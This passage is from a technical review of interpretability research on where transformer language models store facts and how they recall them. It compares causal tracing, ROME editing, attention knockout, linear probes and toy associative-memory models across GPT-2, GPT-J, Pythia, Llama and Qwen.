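Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact into a fresh copy of the model. After the edit, the new attribute was more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose attribute should have stayed the same, the original attribute was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits carried over to other wordings best when ROME changed a middle layer using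 the last subject token. This effect peaked at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects had peaked.

A comparison edit fine-tuned the query, key and value weights of attention layer 33 so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still called the tower a symbol of France. When the model was edited with ROME instead, it called the tower the symbol of Rome.

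The comparison is weak evidence against storage in attention because it changed the editing method as well as the location, and covered only one late attention layer. Like a hand-built construction, a successful ROME edit shows that a feed-forward layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored in that layer.

### From the subject to the attribute

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) followed the information from the subject of a prompt to its last position. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

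The first method, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen tokens in a block of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the attribute by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

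Next, they examined what the subject's representation contains by the time the last position reads it. They compared the vector at the last subject token with every token in the vocabulary and took the 50 best matches. For "Iron Man", the matches at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

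Geva and colleagues looked for the source of these attributes by zeroing the attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing early feed-forward outputs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

The token embeddings contained some of the information, but much less. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens, the attributes rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. With the best single token of each name, the rates were 19.3% and 28.6%. These figures may be too low, because comparing a vector with the vocabulary reads its contents only approximately and works worst in early layers. The measure also counts words related to the subject, whether or not they answer a particular question about it.

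The model still has to select one attribute from the many that the subject's representation contains. Geva and colleagues found the token that best matched each attention layer's output at the last position, and counted an extraction if that token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced the figure for attention to 30.2%, and blocking the other tokens instead reduced it to 31.5%.

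Attention extracted the attribute even though many other tokens were more prominent at the subject. On average, the attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens when the subject's vector was compared with the vocabulary, but it ranked first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. When attention received the subject's vectors from early layers instead, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

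### Attributes in the value-output matrices

This division of labour does not settle how a head produces a single attribute from a vector that contains many. The head might select an attribute that the feed-forward layers have already supplied, or its own value-output matrix might link the subject to the attribute, as in the attention-only toy models.

Geva and colleagues tested the second possibility by multiplying each head's value-output matrix by the token embeddings on both sides, which gives a score for every output token given each input token. They checked whether the right attribute was among the ten highest-scoring outputs for any token of the subject's name. At least one head met this condition in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads contained these links between subjects and attributes, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared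 most often contained hundreds each. Geva and colleagues concluded that attention weights also encode facts.

The tables support this conclusion, but they are an approximation, because a head in an upper layer receives the enriched vector instead of the original token embedding. A head could contain a link from "Beats" to "Apple" and still produce "Apple" by reading an attribute that the feed-forward layers had added. We therefore can't determine from the percentages how many answers came from attention weights. They do show that the usual summary, that feed-forward layers store facts and attention moves them, leaves out part of the evidence from the experiments that support it.

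### Tracing does not predict where editing works

If causal tracing locates the weights that hold a fact, editing should work best where the tracing effect for that fact is largest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and the related method MEMIT edit in this model. The effect peaked in the first three layers for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others.

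ROME still edited these facts successfully. Hase and colleagues scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new attribute, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit at layer 6, with a correlation of −0.13, but the correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

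They then measured how much of the variation in scores they could predict from the choice of layer and from the tracing effect:

| Used to predict the edit score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME succeeded almost everywhere, so these scores left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing accounted for at most a further 3.2%. Tracing results were most strongly linked to edit success when the edit was meant to make the model give the right attribute for a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing.

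The erasure result is the biggest problem for claims about storage, because erasing a fact should be easier in the layer that stores it, even if a new fact can be written into any of several layers. One possible explanation is that other layers may override what a given layer contributes. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have added.

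They think causal tracing and editing test different things, not that tracing is worthless. Tracing finds where the model's activations carry information about a fact, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the answer. Meng and colleagues had treated the agreement between the two as confirmation. But that agreement was between averages, and it could arise because middle layers are good places to edit any fact, whichever layer originally held it.

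Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthen this objection to edits as evidence in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a chosen location, using methods adapted from language model alignment. In one case, edits seemed to confirm that a location encoded a behaviour, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model. They concluded that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

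### Looking for the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem is how causal tracing selects components. It ranks them by their effect on the final answer, so it can rank components that extract an attribute above those that supplied it. Editing the extraction step can change the answer to one prompt but leave the old attribute in the subject's representation, where the model can still retrieve it for another prompt.

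Guo and colleagues tested this on three newer models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For a dataset linking 1,567 athletes to their sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the feed-forward layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that directly raised the score of the right answer, then chose the feed-forward layers that contributed most through those components. Both times, they were looking for the step that adds the attribute to the subject's representation.

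They fine-tuned these layers to replace the facts and compared the results with edits elsewhere, including components chosen by causal tracing and components chosen at random. Each of these choices covered the same number of parameters. Two of their tests were stricter than asking the original question again:

- They asked for the facts in a multiple-choice format, to see whether the old answers came back.
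- They retrained the edited model on the original answers to half of the edited facts, then checked whether it also recovered the other half.

The edits to the lookup layers were more robust in both tests. Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model, which agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

These results are better evidence about the original facts than a successful answer to one prompt, because an edit that only hides a fact should be easier to undo. They fit the view that feed-forward layers supply attributes to the subject's representation. But Guo and colleagues searched for the lookup step only among feed-forward layers, so their search could not have found it in attention weights. An edit to an early step could also be more robust simply because every later component receives the changed representation.

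### Do other model families recall facts in the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models were Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further, which brought the number of models with a Qwen architecture to eight. Each test used a sample of 100 prompts with correct answers, a tenth as many as Meng and colleagues traced.

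In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, as in the original study. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. In the two small Qwen-based models examined most closely, the effect of attention stood out more than that of the feed-forward layers.

A knockout test supported the same conclusion. Choe and colleagues set the attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing attention in early layers substantially lowered this count in most Qwen-based models.

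The severing test gave the opposite result. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when they froze the layer where the effects of each type were most concentrated:

| Model | Feed-forward layer frozen | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

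By this measure, Qwen-2.5-1.5B depends on its feed-forward layers about as heavily as LLaMA-3.2-1B does. The sample of 100 prompts is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 83.55% and 8.25%.

Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of the severing test. When they block one attention layer, information can still reach the token by other routes, whereas a feed-forward layer works on each token separately and has no such alternative route. They therefore trust the knockout test more and conclude that Qwen-based models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention layers.

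Another explanation is that early attention in these models combines the tokens of the subject's name. To recognise Marie Curie at the token "Curie", the model has to get "Marie" from the previous position. Setting early attention to zero would then ruin recall even if the feed-forward layers stored every fact about her. Restoring the clean attention output would help because it would bring back the missing part of the name.

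Name reading would also explain the severing result. That test restores only the last token of the name, so "Marie" stays noisy. Attention would fetch noise from "Marie" whether frozen or not, so freezing it would make little difference. The feed-forward layers would still have to look up the facts, so freezing them would make a large difference.

Choe and colleagues also repeated the restoration experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT family, so joining the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation. But a token can also attend to itself, so even with a one-token subject, the clean attention output may carry information that identifies the subject to later layers. Restoring that output could then help a feed-forward layer retrieve the fact even if attention doesn't store it.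 A more direct test would be to change the early value-output weights and check whether the model's facts change.

The differences do not match model families exactly. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong effect of early attention, and removing early attention impaired LLaMA-3.2-3B more than the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these accounted for the pattern on its own. For instance, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have feed-forward layers of similar width and the same type of attention, but Choe and colleagues place recall mainly in the early feed-forward layers of the LLaMA model and the early attention layers of the Qwen model.

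## How closely do the toy models match recall in pretrained language models?

Toy transformers and pretrained language models both recall facts with attention and feed-forward layers, but apparently use them in opposite orders. In the feed-forward construction of Nichani and colleagues, attention combines the subject and the relation at the last position, and the feed-forward layer then looks up the pair. According to Geva and colleagues, feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J first add many attributes to the subject's vector, and attention later brings the requested one to the last position. The toy layer therefore stores one entry for each pair of subject and relation, while the pretrained layers retrieve facts about a subject whether or not they are requested.

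### A toy model that looks up the subject first

A one-layer transformer that applies attention before the feed-forward layer cannot follow the pretrained order. Its feed-forward layer can add facts to the vector at "France", but only a later attention layer could carry them to the last position. A toy model with two layers could do it. For the query (France, capital), it would work as follows:

1. At the position of "France", the first feed-forward layer adds all the answers about France, encoded so that a later head can tell the capital from the currency.
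2. First-layer attention copies "capital" to the last position.
3. The last position now contains the relation, so its query can activate a second-layer head for capitals. That head reads the vector at "France" and passes on only the part that encodes the capital.

The model would also need a bypass around attention, which Nichani and colleagues' model lacks. Without one, a first-layer head would have to copy the vector for "France" back to the same position before the feed-forward layer could use it.

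The first feed-forward layer would still have to store all $SR$ facts, so it would need about as many parameters as the layer in Theorem 4. But it would only have to distinguish $S$ inputs instead of $SR$. The vectors for different subjects are nearly perpendicular, whereas the inputs for (France, capital) and (France, currency) overlap by half. This would require a longer vector, because all $R$ answers about France have to fit into it at once.

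The third step needs a separate head for each relation, but Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a deeper selector with only two heads per layer. Its first layer copies all the subject's answers to the relation's position. Each later layer checks one binary digit of the relation's number and erases the answers whose digit differs, which halves the number left. With 16 relations, four of these later layers leave a single answer.

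These designs show that a small transformer could follow the order seen in pretrained models, but they don't show that training would produce such a model. The table compares parts of existing toy models with what researchers have observed in pretrained models.

| Toy model | Pretrained models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention adds two tokens and a feed-forward layer looks up the pair | Early attention adds the tokens of a name and feed-forward layers look up the person | The pair is a first and last name instead of a subject and relation |
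| Value-output matrices turn the subject and the relation into lists of answers | Heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes and of the relation's possible answers | Heads read attributes that earlier layers have supplied |
| The trained embedding of a subject contains all its answers | The subject's vector contains many attributes by the middle layers | Layers build most of this vector as the model reads the name |
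| A small feed-forward layer selects the answer | Attention extracts the attribute | A different component makes the selection |

### Joining a name before looking it up

The toy feed-forward construction most closely matches how a pretrained model reads names. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. A first name or surname alone rarely identifies the athlete, so the model has to combine them.

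The team found that the model recalls an athlete's sport in three stages. Attention in the first two layers brings the tokens of the name together at its last token. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The sport is hard to read from this sum with a linear classifier, but the next five feed-forward layers turn the sum into a vector from which such a classifier can read it. Finally, attention heads carry the sport to the last position.

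To test the last stage, the team built a linear classifier entirely from the model's own weights by multiplying the value-output matrix of the most important head, in layer 16, by the output embeddings of the three sports. When this classifier replaced everything the model computes from the athlete's name at layer 16 and later, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Applied to earlier layers, the classifier reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

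Researchers tested the lookup stage by replacing the attention outputs after the first two layers with their averages and removing all text before the name. The remaining feed-forward layers still supported up to 94% accuracy, or 85% if the lookup stopped at layer 6.

This is good evidence that feed-forward layers supply the sport. The head's value-output weights can extract the sport from the later vector but not reliably from the joined name, so those weights don't contain the link between the athlete and the sport. Accuracy rose gradually as the team included more feed-forward layers, which suggests that no single layer holds the whole fact.

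The experiment also helps show whether the model retrieves the sport before or after it uses the relation. In the original prompts, an example about golf came before the athlete's name, so the model could have used it to look up the pair (athlete, sport) as soon as it read the name. Removing the example made the sport only slightly harder to read out, so the model evidently retrieves the sport from the name alone and uses the relation later.

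The study covers one relation with three possible answers. The team chose athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, and acknowledges that some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. The result also doesn't show how other model families read names, but it makes name reading a more plausible explanation for the strong effect of early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen-based models.

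### Votes from several components

Additive recall also has a counterpart in pretrained models. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component's output adds to the score of each possible next token. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, they could also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

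They found four kinds of component that raised the score of the right attribute:

| Component | Reads mostly | Raises the scores of |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Attributes of the subject, whatever the relation |
| Relation heads | The relation | Many possible answers to the relation, whatever the subject |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both groups, with the right attribute favoured |
| Feed-forward layers at the last position | The last position | Many possible answers to the relation |

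A head counted as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads often produced attributes that were irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raised the scores of many cities for any question about a capital, in much the same proportions for every country. The right attribute was the one that gained from both the subject and the relation, so no component had to identify it alone.

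This closely resembles the attention-only construction in how the model combines votes, but not in where it stores the facts. In the toy model, the value-output matrix links the embedding of "France" to Paris, whereas the subject heads in Pythia read a vector that earlier layers have already filled with attributes. Direct attribution credits the head that delivers an attribute to the output, even if a feed-forward layer supplied it.

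The feed-forward layers that Chughtai and colleagues measured at the last position don't appear to hold facts about particular subjects either. They raised the right attribute no more than the relation's other possible answers, and which answers they raised barely changed with the subject. The relation's lists in the toy model also raise the possible answers without singling out the right one.

Chughtai and colleagues also define additivity more loosely than the toy model does. They require several components with different outputs to raise the score of the right attribute, but they allow a token's contribution to the scores to depend on the rest of the prompt. The relation can change how much a subject head attends to the subject, and mixed heads read information about the subject that earlier layers have copied to the relation's tokens. A pretrained model can therefore be additive in their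 sense and still recall the facts about Ann and Ben, whose answers are swapped between two relations.

Their dataset was small and handwritten. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Reading attributes with a linear map

In the toy models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a linear map for each relation could read the answer from the subject's embedding. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had already found such maps in pretrained models. Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of the subject in an intermediate layer, and let $o$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the attribute. For each relation, they approximated everything in between by

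$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ is the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and $b$ is an average offset. The constant $\beta$ is greater than 1 because the derivative alone underestimates how much $o$ changes. The approximation succeeds for a new subject if it gives the same next token as the full model.

The linear approximation agreed with GPT-J more than 60% of the time on almost half of the 47 relations tested, most of which were factual. It did much worse when applied to the subject's token embedding, so the early layers must add something that the linear map depends on. For some relations, it did poorly at every layer. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers for more than 6% of those companies.

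They also tested whether the model uses this information. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, they inverted the map and calculated how $s$ would have to change. In the relations they examined in detail, editing $s$ this way worked about as well as replacing it with the vector of a subject who really had the new attribute. This result is causal evidence that the model reads attributes from the subject's vector, but it doesn't show which weights put them there.

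Another test suggests that GPT-J retrieves the attribute at the subject even when it doesn't output it. Hernandez and colleagues built prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. On 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J ranked the right attribute first only 2% of the time, while a linear map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked it first 54% of the time.

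Ravfogel and colleagues used a stricter target for their probes of pretrained models. For each relation, they trained a linear map to predict the output embedding of the attribute's first token directly from the subject's vector, then tested it on subjects left out of training. They probed five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The data covered 42 relations and 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages.

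The table averages results over the five models. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the right token always ranks first in the whole vocabulary, and each case where it ranks second counts as 0.5. The best layer is chosen separately for each model and category.

| Category | Mean reciprocal rank at the token embeddings | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Right token first at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
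| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network, but their detailed results vary more. The best layer for programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B was a quarter of the way through, while the last layer was best for every category in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scores often change little across the upper layers, so the exact position of the peak may not matter much.

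The researchers had used Claude, a language model, to compile the facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a human-curated dataset that matches Wikipedia text with facts from Wikidata. They kept only facts that each model could recall. In the three models, the best layer ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Overall accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through all three networks.

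Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that these probes are correlational. They are also weaker evidence of storage than the same test in a toy model with random facts, because with real facts a map can also learn that certain names go with certain countries or languages. The scores at the token embeddings may partly reflect these associations. The improvement in later layers is consistent with earlier layers adding attributes to the subject, but it could also come from combining the parts of a name into a better clue. Even if earlier layers did add the attributes, either attention or feed-forward layers could have done so.

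### Why some relations are easier to read than others

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear map's success depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains. In Olmo-3-7B, the map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. They tried to predict these differences without using the relation. They put reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries, into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and took the derivative of the model's output at each one. They averaged these derivatives to estimate which tokens a given subject's vector favoured, then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer for each relation.

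Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear map. The prediction failed for some relations. Linear maps did well on the gender of a name even though names aren't known for their gender, because there are only two answers to choose from. They did worse than predicted on people's parents and companies' chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers.

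Rohweder and colleagues also point out a flaw in the earlier studies' tests, which scored only the first token of an attribute. When they asked for people's universities, the first token of the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can get that token right without containing the fact. Their own success rates may be slightly too high, because they chose the layer and the constant $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored.

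They suggest that associative memory and storage in the subject's vector could be compatible theories of pretrained models. Early and middle layers could look up facts about the subject, as an associative memory does, producing a vector from which later layers select an answer. If so, a linear map that reads "Paris" from the vector for France is reading the output of a lookup, and the fact may still be stored in the feed-forward weights that performed it.

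### How the toy tasks could bias the answer

In most toy tasks, each subject is a single token. This favours storage in attention, because a value-output matrix can link the whole subject to its answers. With two-token names, the matrix would have to add a separate score from each token. Suppose Adam Smith and Ben Jones play basketball, while Adam Jones and Ben Smith play baseball. No fixed scores for the four name tokens can get all four athletes right, because both pairs of athletes use the same four tokens and so have the same total score for each sport. Once attention has combined the two tokens of a name, a feed-forward layer can look up the full name. When the embeddings are trainable, single-token subjects also favour storage in the embeddings.

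Toy tasks use random facts, which could bias the result toward either attention or feed-forward layers. Real facts contain patterns, such as the link between French names and the French language, that a linear map can use without storing each person separately. Toy tasks leave out these patterns, so they may understate what attention and the embeddings can do. But real answers are also unevenly distributed, and a linear memory works less well when many subjects share a popular answer. A feed-forward layer handles this problem better, but the toy tasks hide it by spreading answers evenly.

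Toy tasks also usually give each fact a single wording. In the task of Nichani and colleagues, the noise changes from prompt to prompt but the relation is always the same token, so the input for (France, capital) stays nearly constant once attention has learned to ignore the noise. In real text, the relation may be "is the capital of", "has its seat of government in" or a question several sentences long. A layer that looks up the pair would have to treat all these versions as the same input, whereas a model that retrieves facts at the subject can store each fact once and let later attention handle the wording. A single wording therefore makes storing facts by pair at the last position easier than it would be in a language model.

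The one-layer design rules out retrieval at the subject. It may also put the feed-forward layer at a disadvantage early in training, when its input comes through untrained attention. In a deeper model with bypasses, an early feed-forward layer receives the subject's token directly. This could help it learn facts sooner, although the error signal would have to pass through later layers that are also untrained.

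Toy models with fixed embeddings overstate how much attention and the feed-forward layer have to store between them, though fixing the embeddings doesn't clearly favour either one. The overstatement probably matters most for subjects with their own token, such as well-known countries, and least for people whose names share tokens with many others.

Nichani and colleagues give each relation its own set of answers, which favours attention, but pretrained models must handle relations that share answers.

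### Finding individual facts in the weights of larger models

Nichani and colleagues leave open how to locate specific facts and to what extent larger models use associative memories like theirs. The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues and the experiments of Rohweder and colleagues bear on the second question, but they examine the subject's vector instead of the weights that produced it. The tests of Choe and colleagues don't separate storing a fact from delivering the tokens needed to look it up.

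The Google DeepMind experiment comes closer because it isolates the feed-forward layers that perform the lookup and shows that the head's own weights can't replace them. But it locates the sports of a whole group of athletes across several layers, not one athlete's sport in particular weights. A more direct test would be to swap weights between two copies of a model, trained from the same starting weights on the same names and wordings but different facts. Researchers could exchange either the early feed-forward weights or the value-output weights and see which exchange changed the answers.
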